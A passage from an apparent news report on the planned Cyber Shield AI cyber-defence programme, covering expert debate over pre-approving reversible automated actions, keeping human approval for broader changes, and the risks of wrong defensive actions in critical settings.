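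Cyber Shield's rollout would begin cautiously, with trials by network defenders in government and critical sectors. The Record notes that fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, one of Cyber Shield's six planned functions, doesn't exist yet. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* quotes practitioners who doubt that organisations with old equipment and slow patching could operate at machine speed.

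There is less disagreement about actions that are fast and easy to undo. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, proposes approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with tested ways to undo them, and keeping human approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects. For example, an agent could cut a suspicious PC off from the network for ten minutes while a person decides whether to wipe it. A hundred needless isolations a day would lose about 17 hours of work, compared with 200 hours for a hundred needless wipes at two hours each.

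An action that is easy to undo can still do serious harm. Isolating a hospital's database server for ten minutes might interrupt treatment, and an intruder could provoke the isolation again as soon as it ended. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports Cyber Shield because human-speed defence will struggle against automated attacks. But he warns in Professional Security that in critical environments the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. Chismon wants research into how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. One of his examples is using AI to analyse traffic logs and prove that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. A defender could then block an unused route automatically without cutting off someone who depends on it.
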